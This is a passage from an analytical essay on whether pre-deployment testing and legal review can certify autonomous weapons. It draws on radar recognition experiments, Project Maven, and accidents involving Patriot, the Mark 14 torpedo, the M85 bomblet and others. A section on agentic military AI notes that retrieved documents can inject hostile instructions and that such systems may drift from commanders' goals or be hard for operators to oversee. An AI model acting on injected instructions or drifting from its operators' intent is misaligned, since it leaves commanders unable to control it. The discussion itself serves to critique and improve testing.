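One of Shaya's experiments suggests how such mistakes can arise. Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types at both a shallow and a steep depression angle, and on ten other types only at the shallow angle. Shaya then tested the networks on those ten types at the steep angle. When the two angles were 45° apart, the networks classified 9.0% of the pictures correctly, compared with 22.4% when they were trained without any steep pictures. They classified 89.5% of the pictures as one of the 30 types they had already seen at the steep angle, apparently because they had learned to associate that angle with those types.

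An army could easily make the same mistake with the munition. Suppose it hurriedly adds new overhead pictures of enemy radar vehicles to the training set, but no overhead pictures of civilian trucks. The network might then treat the overhead view itself as a sign of a radar vehicle. Nobody seems to have tested this case, but it follows the same pattern, and the army would have introduced the fault by adding accurate data.

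Shaya notes that a radar's operators always know its angle, so they could pass a picture to a human analyst whenever that angle is too far from any in the training data. This works for a reconnaissance aircraft, but a munition whose data link has failed cannot send the picture to an analyst and can only hold its fire.

### Snow, jungle and tanks without turrets

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses AI to find military objects in drone and satellite pictures. In 2024 the Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reported that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but that Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book about the project, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% success rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead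 of yellow dust.

These are press figures for older versions of the software, published without the number of pictures or the scoring rules. But they agree with the radar experiments, in which changing the background was among the most damaging changes. The military has meanwhile come to rely heavily on Maven, which is good evidence that commanders find it useful but weak evidence about its accuracy in snow. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as would have been possible before.

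The book also mentions that Maven's algorithms struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A careful tester could have photographed snow and jungle before the war, but the fighting itself produced the turretless tanks, along with burned fields and collapsed buildings. As a result, a battlefield in its second year may look quite different from the photographs engineers took in its first month.

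### Too many combinations to test

Testers can try the munition in snow, in jungle or against wrecked tanks, but testing every combination of conditions is impractical. Suppose ten factors affect how well it recognises a truck, such as the ground, the weather, the viewing angle, the load on the roof and the strength of the jamming, and each has five settings. That gives 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing the munition on one truck in each combination would take more than 18 years at one trial a minute, day and night. Demonstrating an error rate of 1 in 1,000 separately in every combination would take about 29 billion trials.

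Collecting real pictures is slow as well. For *ATRNet-STAR*, eight people gathered data over six months, and 14 more spent about four months labelling it. The result is the largest public collection of its kind. Yet the team took most of the pictures at night, in a light wind and without rain, and photographed only 11 of the 40 vehicle types in woodland. It also parked the vehicles well apart, so the pictures provide little information about crowded car parks.

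*Combinatorial test design* reduces the number of trials needed. Testers choose a set of trials in which every *pair* of settings occurs at least once, such as snow with heavy jamming or snow with a ladder on the roof, instead of trying every combination. Ten factors with five settings each have 1,125 such pairs. A single trial covers 45 of them, because it fixes all ten factors, and fewer than 50 well-chosen trials can cover them all. To cover every group of three settings, testers need at least 125 trials and in practice perhaps a few hundred. The method suits ordinary software, where one or two particular conditions are enough to trigger many of the faults.

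Covering every pair of settings in 50 trials would be a sensible way to test the munition, but it would leave a lot untested. If the munition fails only when snow, a low viewing angle, a ladder and a nearby wall occur together, the trials will probably miss the fault, since they can include at most 8% of all groups of four settings. One trial per pair is also too few to show how often the munition fails. If it errs on one in 100 trucks in snow and jamming, it will usually get the one truck in the trial right. The "snow" setting also has to represent everything from a light dusting to a metre of wet drifts.

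The method also requires testers to name the ten factors beforehand. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out that efficient test designs only work if people can divide up or bound the space of behaviour well enough for a sample to represent the whole. They add that measures of how much of that space the tests cover are hard to interpret for learned behaviour. Two pictures that a tester would put in the same category may differ in a detail that affects the network's output but that no person would consider important.

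A certificate names the conditions it covers, but somebody has to know when the weapon is operating outside them. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), Philip Koopman, an American safety engineer who works mostly on driverless cars, criticises the British defence standard on safety, which calls for an argument that a system is safe "in a given operating environment". He objects that real environments change and that nobody has defined them completely. An approval for "open country in daylight" has the same weakness, because it would still apply to a field where a thousand refugees had camped overnight.

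### Surprises that each happen once

Running a system for a long time and fixing whatever goes wrong may not make up for testers' inability to anticipate every situation. Koopman (2018) shows why with simple arithmetic. In the example, a driverless car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. Engineers test it for a billion miles and then fix every problem that has turned up.

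In one version of the world, there are 100 different surprises, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. Together they produce one surprise per million miles. Each turns up about ten times during the test, so the engineers find nearly all of them and the car becomes very safe.

In the other version, there are 100,000 different surprises, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. They also add up to one per million miles, so the two cars look equally dangerous at first. But a billion miles of testing uncovers only about 1% of these surprises, or about a thousand. After the engineers fix them, the car still goes only 1.01 million miles between surprises, up from 1 million.

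The general rule is short. If there are N surprises, each with a rate of λ per mile, the chance that a particular one stays hidden for T miles is e^(−λT). The rate that remains after the fixes is therefore

N × λ × e^(−λT)

In the first world λT is 10, so only e^(−10) of the danger remains, or about 1 part in 22,000. In the second λT is 0.01, so e^(−0.01) of it remains, or about 99%. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* when rare events make up much of the total.

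Testers can get some idea of which world they are in by counting how often each surprise repeats. Both tests produce about 1,000 surprises. In the first world, the same 100 keep coming back. In the second, about 990 occur once and only about five occur twice. A log made up mostly of new problems suggests that many more remain, even if engineers have fixed every one in the log.

Rare events also become a problem when a weapon is fielded. Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, points out that a much larger fleet reveals the rarest events. A thousand munitions that each pass 200 trucks would encounter 200,000 trucks, nearly 70 times as many as the 2,995 in the test. Airlines also discover rare faults this way, but they learn far more from each one.

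How heavy the tail is remains an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail" on one of his slides. His arithmetic also assumes that each fix removes only one surprise. But a good engineer who sees the munition attack a cement mixer will look into other vehicles with rotating drums, and may remove a dozen surprises at once. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman agrees that generalising from observed cases to classes of unusual situations will help, but he doubts that driving, failing and fixing can be enough by itself.

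Driverless cars have done better than this argument might suggest. Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, even when strange events are counted, according to The Drive. But when a car is stuck, people can advise it remotely. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* calls this remote assistance "the unlikely hero". Militaries want to rely on testing instead of human judgment mainly when no such help is available.

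### An enemy who studies the weapon

An enemy has a strong incentive to find out what the munition does badly and create those conditions more often. Weather can also expose a weakness, such as difficulty recognising trucks in snow, but only by chance.

Suppose that all of the munition's errors come from one unusual kind of roof load, which it always mistakes for a radar, and that 1 truck in 1,000 carries such a load. Its false-acceptance rate is then 1 in 1,000. The testers measured it fairly and the certificate is correct. If the enemy works this out and puts similar loads on 1 truck in 10, the rate rises to about 1 in 10, a hundred times the certified figure, although the munition has not changed.

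The formulas for test results assume that nobody chooses the trucks to exploit the munition's weaknesses. They describe an average over ordinary traffic, but a capable enemy tries to present the worst case as often as possible. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) therefore calls for recognition systems that perform steadily under jamming and deliberately misleading inputs as well as under natural variation.

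Armies have long used decoys and camouflage. With decoys in the square, there are more objects the munition will accept, so it is more likely to strike a decoy before it finds a real radar. Camouflage lowers the munition's 95% chance of accepting a radar vehicle when it meets one.

Military equipment that looks civilian causes the worst problem, because correcting for it can hurt people who had no part in the deception. If the enemy hides its radars in delivery vans, engineers can retrain the munition to find them, but it will then probably accept more civilian vans as targets. Better testing can measure this tradeoff between missing radars and endangering drivers, but not eliminate it.

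The enemy can also learn what fools a munition before its users do. Enemy soldiers can inspect the wreckage to see what it attacked, while the people who launched it may never find out. A trick that fools one munition will usually fool every copy until an update arrives. Each update then makes some of the old test results less relevant, so the munition needs further testing.

Testing against a thinking opponent is still useful. People who play the enemy in trials find real weaknesses, leaving fewer for the other side to exploit. They can also report the error rate for the worst kinds of truck they could devise, as well as the average. This would give the officials a better idea of how the weapon performs in a hostile setting, though it would cover only the tricks the testers tried.

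### Software that plans as well as recognises

The munition's network only assigns a score to an image. Militaries are now also buying *agentic* AI, systems that pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own sources and tools. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to search intelligence continuously and present commanders with options.

Richard and colleagues examined whether established test methods suit agentic systems when they help direct military forces (command and control). They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind the practices. They argue that agentic systems weaken all eight.

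| What established tests assume | How an agentic system weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | It works out sequences of actions while running, and similar requests can lead to very different ones |
| Testers can specify the inputs | It chooses what to look up, and a retrieved document can contain hostile instructions |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | New tools and further agents can join after approval |
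| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step depends on the one before, so small early differences grow |
| Test evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored memories alter its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | It breaks goals into smaller ones and reorders them, and may drift from what the commander meant |
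| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents send each other unscripted messages, and answers that are sound separately can conflict |
| An operator can understand the system and step in | It is opaque and quick, and one person may have to watch many agents |

A hypothetical scenario illustrates the problem with objectives. A system reorders priorities across several levels of command, either because new intelligence came in or because it misinterpreted the commander. The resulting orders would look the same in both cases.

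Much of the table does not apply to the munition. If its engineers freeze the network, the same image produces the same score every time, and the network retains no memory from one flight to the next. Richard and colleagues exclude classical machine learning from their analysis, so citing the paper against a simple recognition network applies it beyond its scope. The first two assumptions do seem doubtful for the munition too, since nobody can specify everything its seeker will see above a town, but this is an inference from the radar experiments, not a finding of the review.

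The review covers only public documents, and secret programmes may have solved some of these problems. The researchers ran no tests of their own. They mostly inferred likely effects from the properties of agentic systems, and also held about a dozen interviews with experts they knew personally. The review is best read as an account of the assumptions behind published methods, and it gives no failure rate for any weapon.

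If an agentic system chooses the square where a munition will be used, the commander might also rely on that system for the number of trucks on the roads. A munition approved only for areas with fewer than 200 trucks would then depend on a count that no test of the munition could check. Richard and colleagues think that narrower claims about agentic systems can still be justified, such as claims about a limited role under stated conditions. They cite driverless cars, whose makers declare the roads, speeds and weather in which a car is meant to work, but note that a contested battlefield is much harder to describe in advance.

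### Where conditions vary less

Defenders of tested weapons can reply that most of these examples involve vehicles on cluttered ground, which is about the hardest setting. The sea has no grass, ladders or delivery vans, and far from shipping lanes it may contain almost nothing except the target. The Phalanx already benefits from this, and an enemy cannot make its missiles fly slow and high without also making them easier to shoot down.

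Radar transmitters are another favourable case. A radar has to transmit to work, and a weapon that homes in on the signal does not depend on snow or the colour of the ground. The results for *ATRNet-STAR* offer some indirect support, since changes in the imaging radar's settings reduced performance far less than changes of scene. In general, shift seems least dangerous where the weapon recognises something the target must do to pose a threat.

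The reply is strong for those settings, and it supports certificates limited to them. It is weaker when the enemy can leave the favourable setting at will. If a radar crew switches off its transmitter, the AARGM-ER has to rely on its own radar, and the problems of angles and backgrounds return. Coastal waters also contain fishing boats and ferries. Even in missile defence, enemies keep developing new missiles, and the Patriot system has shot down friendly aircraft.

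People also do badly in unfamiliar conditions. The soldiers in the Maven comparison failed to identify about one tank in six, and they presumably also do worse in snow. The F-15 pilots who shot down two American helicopters in 1994 had excellent eyesight and years of training. A soldier who has studied one army's vehicles may be hopeless at identifying another's, and can be as confident as Simpson's program while being wrong. Critics of autonomous weapons make an unfair comparison when they set a machine's performance in bad conditions against a person's in good ones.

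A fair comparison would show people and the weapon's software the same snowy pictures. People might still have an advantage, because they know things that no set of vehicle pictures contains. Almost anyone can see that a tank without a turret is a wreck, even if they have never seen one before. But an operator who watches a blurred video feed for 12 seconds may get little chance to use that knowledge.

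Some people who work with these systems respond by limiting them to narrow uses and keeping an operator involved. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Cropsey, an official in charge of the Air Force's battle-network programmes, says that in narrow uses operators still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like, so they can check them. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said an operator makes the final decision to strike, and one cited the danger to civilians. The companies have commercial reasons to say this, but they also build for a battlefield with snow, wrecked tanks and an enemy that adapts.

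## What happened in combat to weapons that had passed their tests

Few weapons that select their own targets have been used in combat long enough to leave a public record. The most useful evidence comes from older weapons that automated part of an attack, such as detonating a warhead or identifying which radar tracks are missiles. Investigators have compared some of these weapons' test results with their performance in combat.

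### A torpedo with three faults

The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 submarine torpedo. Its secret magnetic exploder was supposed to set off the warhead beneath a ship's keel, where the blast does the most damage. In 1926 the Navy had fired two live warheads with an early version of the exploder at an old submarine, and one failed to explode. Later trials mostly used practice heads without explosive, because each torpedo cost about $10,000 and the Navy wanted to recover it.

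Submarine captains soon reported torpedoes that passed under ships, exploded early, or hit without exploding. The Bureau of Ordnance, which had developed the torpedo, tended to blame the crews. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had his men fire several through a fishing net off Australia, and the holes showed that the torpedoes ran about 11 feet too deep. Earlier tests had missed the fault because the practice heads weighed less than real warheads and the testers' depth recorder had an error similar to the torpedo's own.

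Correcting the depth made the magnetic exploder's faults easier to see. It often went off early or not at all, partly because the earth's magnetic field in the Pacific differs from the field off New England, where engineers had developed the exploder. The Pacific Fleet's commander ordered crews to disable it in June 1943. They relied instead on the contact exploder, and in July the submarine *Tinosa* hit a stationary tanker with torpedo after torpedo that did not explode. Lockwood's staff fired torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff and dropped warheads from a crane onto steel plate. They found that a square hit, which captains had been trained to aim for, jammed the firing pin, while a glancing hit often set off the exploder. The Navy had better pins by that autumn, almost two years into the war.

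The Mark 14 is mainly an argument for more testing, because the Navy could have tested it with a net, a cliff and a crane in 1935. But its faults also hid one another. While torpedoes were running under ships, hardly anyone could learn that the firing pin jammed. Fixing a weapon's first fault may therefore be the start of finding the others.

### Bomblets tested by the thousand

The M85, an Israeli bomblet about the size of a large battery, had been tested before it was used in combat. An artillery shell scatters 49 of them, and each should explode on impact. If one does not, a second fuze should destroy it shortly afterwards, so that no live explosive remains for a farmer or child to find. Its maker, Israel Military Industries, claimed that fewer than 1% failed.

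*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study for the charity Norwegian People's Aid, compared the M85 bomblet's failure rate in tests with its failure rate in southern Lebanon, where Israel used it in 2006. In Norway's trials that year, 104 of 9,408 bomblets failed (1.11%). At the three Lebanese sites with enough evidence for a firm figure, the failure rates were at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%.

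The sample in Norway was large enough that chance could hardly explain the gap. If the failures were independent, 104 in 9,408 would suggest a true rate between about 0.9% and 1.3%, far below 10%. The trials accurately measured the failure rate for Norwegian guns firing at a flat range covered in hard gravel.

The gravel also left the backup fuze, the self-destruct mechanism, almost untested. The impact fuze works best on hard ground, so only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets depended on the backup, which failed in nine of them. Without the backup, the failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%. Officials who credited the low rate to the self-destruct mechanism were mostly seeing how well the impact fuze worked on gravel.

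Most of the ground in Lebanon was hard, so soft ground is not the main explanation for the failures there. The Israeli crews were also professionals working under little stress. King and colleagues give more weight to the forces on the bomblet as it leaves the gun and the shell. A stronger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, and more bomblets then fail. The Norwegian guns could use at most five charge modules, and the failure rate with five was 1.47%. Israel's longer guns can use six. Many of the duds in Lebanon had damage from being pushed out of the shell or, apparently, from excessive spin.

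The Lebanese figures have weaknesses as well. The researchers knew of 19 sites where the M85 had landed and examined six in detail. They only knew of a site if somebody had reported unexploded bomblets there, so they would have missed any place where every bomblet worked. At another site, a different clearance group put the failure rate at 1.5–3%, though it expected a fuller search to find more. The researchers also left out shells that had failed to open properly, and including them would have raised the rates. The 10% is not a reliable average for the whole war, but the results from the three sites are hard to reconcile with 1%.

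The United Nations estimated that 30–40% of all the cluster bombs Israel fired into Lebanon had failed. Israeli defence officials put the figure below 15% and blamed old American stock, according to Reuters' *IDF to halt use of US cluster bombs*. Their remedy was to switch to the M85, which failed much less often than the American bomblets. The switch did not reduce the difference between the M85's failure rates in tests and in combat.

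Britain had fired more than 100,000 M85 submunitions in Iraq in 2003, when its commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. Human Rights Watch found that the promise of a low rate had "lulled" British forces into taking less care with them. A favourable test result can make a weapon more dangerous if it persuades people to use the weapon where they otherwise would not. In March 2007 Britain banned its older cluster munitions but kept the M85, which it called "smart". The Cluster Munition Coalition complained about this in *UK moves closer to cluster bomb ban, but keeps unacceptable weapons* (2007). Britain gave up the M85 in 2008, and the new Convention on Cluster Munitions prohibited it for the states that joined.

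The negotiators had considered exempting bomblets that failed less than 1% of the time. King and colleagues objected that nobody could check such a limit, because the rate depends heavily on how the testers run the test. The argument returned when Lithuania left the treaty, citing better safety mechanisms. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) reissued the study and denied that any bomblet can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that monitors have found evidence of new production in several countries, including Israel.

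The M85's fuze only has to detect that it has hit the ground, which is far simpler than choosing a target by telling a radar vehicle from a truck. A tenfold gap between test and combat on such a simple task is a reason to distrust low error rates measured on a test range for harder tasks, though it doesn't show how large the gap would be for another weapon.

### Patriot in Iraq

The American Patriot air-defence system comes much closer to target selection, because its computer decides what each radar track is. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot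 works lower down, where there are many more aircraft that it could mistake for missiles.

The Army had tested Patriot and used it in the 1991 Gulf War. When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, the system did well at its main task, defending against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

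The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As the aircraft began to descend, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen.

The British inquiry's summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), lists several contributing causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, when they could have covered only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered an electronic challenge with a coded "friend" signal, was not working, probably because of a power failure that gave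 the aircrew no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler challenge. Its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew knew little about the air traffic around them. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but they had trained to react quickly and trust the system.

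American investigators gave more weight to the transponder. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules. This finding suggests the rules were inadequate, since the crew followed them and still destroyed a friendly aircraft.

Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that nobody could fire without a second look. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed within two weeks. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But one battery under his command was in automatic mode, so the order released a missile. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker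 found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

#### How common friendly aircraft were

The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, while Patriot had only nine enemy missiles to engage. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1. With about 60 Patriot units on the ground, it estimated that units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen.

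The two accidents made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable, but they were also two in 41,000 sorties, or about 1 in 20,500. A tester would need about 61,000 friendly flights without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 20,500. That is about 50% more flights than the coalition flew in the war. The radar-hunting munition has the same base-rate problem among trucks, but here the error rate is far lower and the aircraft are real.

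Some of the dangerous conditions had already turned up in trials. The Defense Science Board says the transponder system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and is puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Hawley says similar incidents had occurred in operational tests, and that he had warned the Army in 1992 about its reliance on the automatic mode. A better test programme would not have helped much if the Army was going to ignore the results.

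After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, changes to the displays and software, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army added checks before firing and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but it did not lengthen their training much.

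A person decided to fire at the Tornado, and another gave the order that led to the loss of the F/A-18, so the Patriot accidents are not a clean test of the strong claim that certification can replace the operator. But neither person had much to go on except what the computer reported. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". An operator in that position resembles the person who presses a button when a light comes on, whom Horowitz and Scharre did not count as being in control. The accidents are therefore evidence against trusting the software's classifications in crowded skies, and equally against assuming that an operator will correct its mistakes.

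### A missile that captains did not want to fire

The anti-ship Tomahawk, which the US Navy introduced in the early 1980s, found and hit target ships in tests but was never fired in combat, so it had no accidents there. A ship or submarine could launch it at an enemy vessel about 460 kilometres away, far beyond the horizon. The missile would then fly to the area where the vessel was expected to be and search with its own radar.

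At about 880 kilometres an hour, the flight took roughly half an hour. A warship making 30 knots could travel 28 kilometres in that time, so it might be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres. The missile might find a tanker or a neutral warship there first. The tests could show that the seeker worked when a target was within reach, but not which ships would be in the circle when the missile arrived.

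Former officers have explained that captains were reluctant to fire the missile without good, recent information about the target, which the Navy often could not supply at long range. The Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s and converted many to attack fixed targets on land. The captains' doubts were one reason, and another was that the Soviet navy was no longer a serious opponent.

The case is still useful because these officers had strong professional reasons to want a weapon with such a range. They could not have learned what was in the area from better tests of the seeker, but they could have from a patrol aircraft overhead. They may also have been too cautious. A captain who refuses to fire a weapon that would have worked may lose his own ship, and if a missile is never fired, there is no evidence of whether it would have worked.

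### Defences that fire by themselves

Patriot's nine missile engagements are among the best evidence in favor of automatic weapons. The intercepts were too fast and complicated for people to carry out by hand, and the Defense Science Board recorded no damage or deaths among coalition forces from the missiles. *Patriots hold your applause* (2003) describes an analysis by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who argued that the Iraqi missiles were slower and easier targets than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriot could not stop Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board accepted that the missiles Patriot engaged were relatively slow but thought their short range made them demanding in other ways.

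In 1991 Patriot had failed because of a condition that had nothing to do with the target. On 25 February a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Register (2004) quotes the finding of Congress's auditors that a software problem in the weapons control computer had kept the battery from tracking it. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1, which it stored in binary with a tiny error of about 0.000000095. After 100 hours it had counted 3.6 million tenths, and the error had grown to

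3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

When a Scud struck Dhahran in 1991, the clock in the Patriot battery defending the area was off by about a third of a second. A Scud covers more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. The designers had expected batteries to move often and run for only hours at a time. Israeli users had noticed the drift two weeks earlier, and engineers had written a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Restarting the computer would also have reset the clock, but nobody had told the crews how often to do it.

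The Phalanx gun has long protected ships, nearly always without needing to fire. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* reportedly used it to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile. A land version protected American bases in Iraq while operators checked for friendly aircraft, and the Army has credited it with shooting down more than 100 rockets and mortar shells.

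The Phalanx gun's known accidents mostly involve a friendly ship or aircraft near the target. During a 1989 exercise, a Phalanx hit a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell, and some rounds struck the bridge of USS *Iwo Jima* and killed an officer. In the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate USS *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, strips of metal foil that confuse radars. The gun fired at the chaff and hit the battleship, but no one was seriously injured. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target for it. The crew ejected safely, and investigators blamed an officer for giving the firing order too early.

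These accidents fit Corn's view that trust in the Phalanx depends on the area around it being empty. A navy can often ensure this by keeping ships apart and switching on the automatic mode only when it expects an attack. An army flying munitions over a road can't control the traffic below in the same way.

### Errors by people with working equipment

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilians and the Iranian military. The plane was an Airbus on a scheduled trip to Dubai. About seven minutes after takeoff, the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

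The ship carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft. The recorded data showed that Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner as a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code. But a crewman had linked the airliner to a military code, probably from another aircraft near the airport, and others reported that it was descending towards the ship. Captain Will Rogers, who expected an attack and got no answer to his radio warnings, gave the order to fire.

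Engineers had tested whether Aegis could track aircraft more thoroughly than whether a frightened crew could read it correctly during a gun battle. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so crewmen had to compare successive altitude figures. The Navy's investigation recommended better displays, and the Navy later funded years of research into decisions under stress.

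A machine that followed Aegis's data might well have spared the airliner, which makes this the strongest case in the record for taking such a decision away from people. Patriot's computer, however, did follow its data, and it classified a descending Tornado as a missile. Whether the machine or the person does better depends on which of them has the correct picture, and the crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot battery did not think they had time to find out.

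#### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawks struck a school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reported that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Within a week, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. By late September, the Pentagon had still not released its report or publicly accepted responsibility, and a spokesperson said the incident remained under investigation. The details below therefore come mostly from officials who spoke anonymously.

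These officials describe a series of small failures. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite pictures show that walls separated the school from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 picture shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

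The outdated entry then went into Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, with the other potential targets. Maven cut much of the work of preparing such lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command expected the software to flag outdated information, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

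People also had fewer chances to catch the error. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. It is unclear whether one would have revealed the school.

United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies.

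If the officials' account is right, the missiles worked as tested and hit the coordinates that people had given them. The failure at Minab was therefore one of human judgment, exercised in advance and from a database, much as in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Nobody in the account looked at the school that morning and decided to attack it. A person who had looked at a recent picture might have seen the pitch, and so might software designed to check for one. The case is poor evidence that approval by several people is enough, for either a target or a weapon.

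### The uses that nobody counts

A single accident can prove that a weapon fails under some condition, but calculating an accident rate requires a count of all the weapon's uses. Three accidents in a thousand hours would be appalling, while three in several million might be acceptable. At least a rough count exists for Patriot in 2003, but there is none for the Phalanx. The three Phalanx accidents described above happened over decades in which many navies switched the gun on, and nobody has published the hours it spent in automatic mode.

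Near misses are even harder to count. Hawley heard anecdotal reports that Patriot nearly shot down friendly aircraft in 1991, but no aircraft was lost, and the Army left that war very pleased with the system. A count of accidents alone would have included none for Patriot while its crews were learning to trust it too much.

Public reports can understate or overstate how often automatic weapons fail. The Tornado's loss is unusually well documented because two governments investigated it and the British recovered the flight recorder, but a munition that hits a farm truck behind enemy lines may never appear in any report. Dramatic accidents also attract more attention than successes, so a list of famous failures makes automatic weapons look worse than they are.

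Armed forces can overstate successes too. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. The Army later claimed much lower rates, and in 1992 Congress's auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The true figure might have been higher, but there was too little evidence to establish it.

A weapon's clean record after an accident can be misleading. After Patriot shot down a friendly F/A-18 in the 2003 campaign, it shot down no more friendly aircraft, but it also launched no more missiles, because the Air Force had taken over the decision to fire and Iraq had stopped firing missiles.

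## Whether a legal review before fielding can replace precautions in each attack

Even if the radar-hunting munition performed in combat exactly as it had in its tests, its attacks would still have to be lawful. The fourth premise of the claim is that meeting the specification ensures this. The law of armed conflict requires states to review whether a weapon is lawful before they field it, and this duty fits the claim well because it is carried out in advance. But the law also imposes duties on the people responsible for each attack, and the claim holds only if the review covers those too.

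### What reviewers decide under Article 36

Article 36 belongs to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A member state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The state may not use a weapon that would break the law in all circumstances, and must restrict how its forces use one that would do so only in some. In a 2006 guide for reviewers, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes this prohibition and this restriction as the article's two aims.

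According to an ICRC factsheet, reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans biological weapons, and then apply the rules that cover all weapons. They judge the weapon on its normal or expected use and, according to the ICRC's commentary, need not foresee every misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon.

A weapon can therefore pass a review and still be unlawful to use in many attacks. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, give the example of the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991. The missiles were too inaccurate to hit a particular military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful. But Iraq could have lawfully fired them at troops in open desert, so the missile was not unlawful in itself.

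The result of a legal review depends largely on how the state expects to use the weapon. In Schmitt and Thurnher's view, a weapon built to attack people in cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not tell soldiers from civilians. A weapon with equally poor sensors would not be unlawful in itself if it was meant for places without civilians and its users could keep it there. The radar-hunting munition might therefore fail a review for use in towns but pass one for use in deserts.

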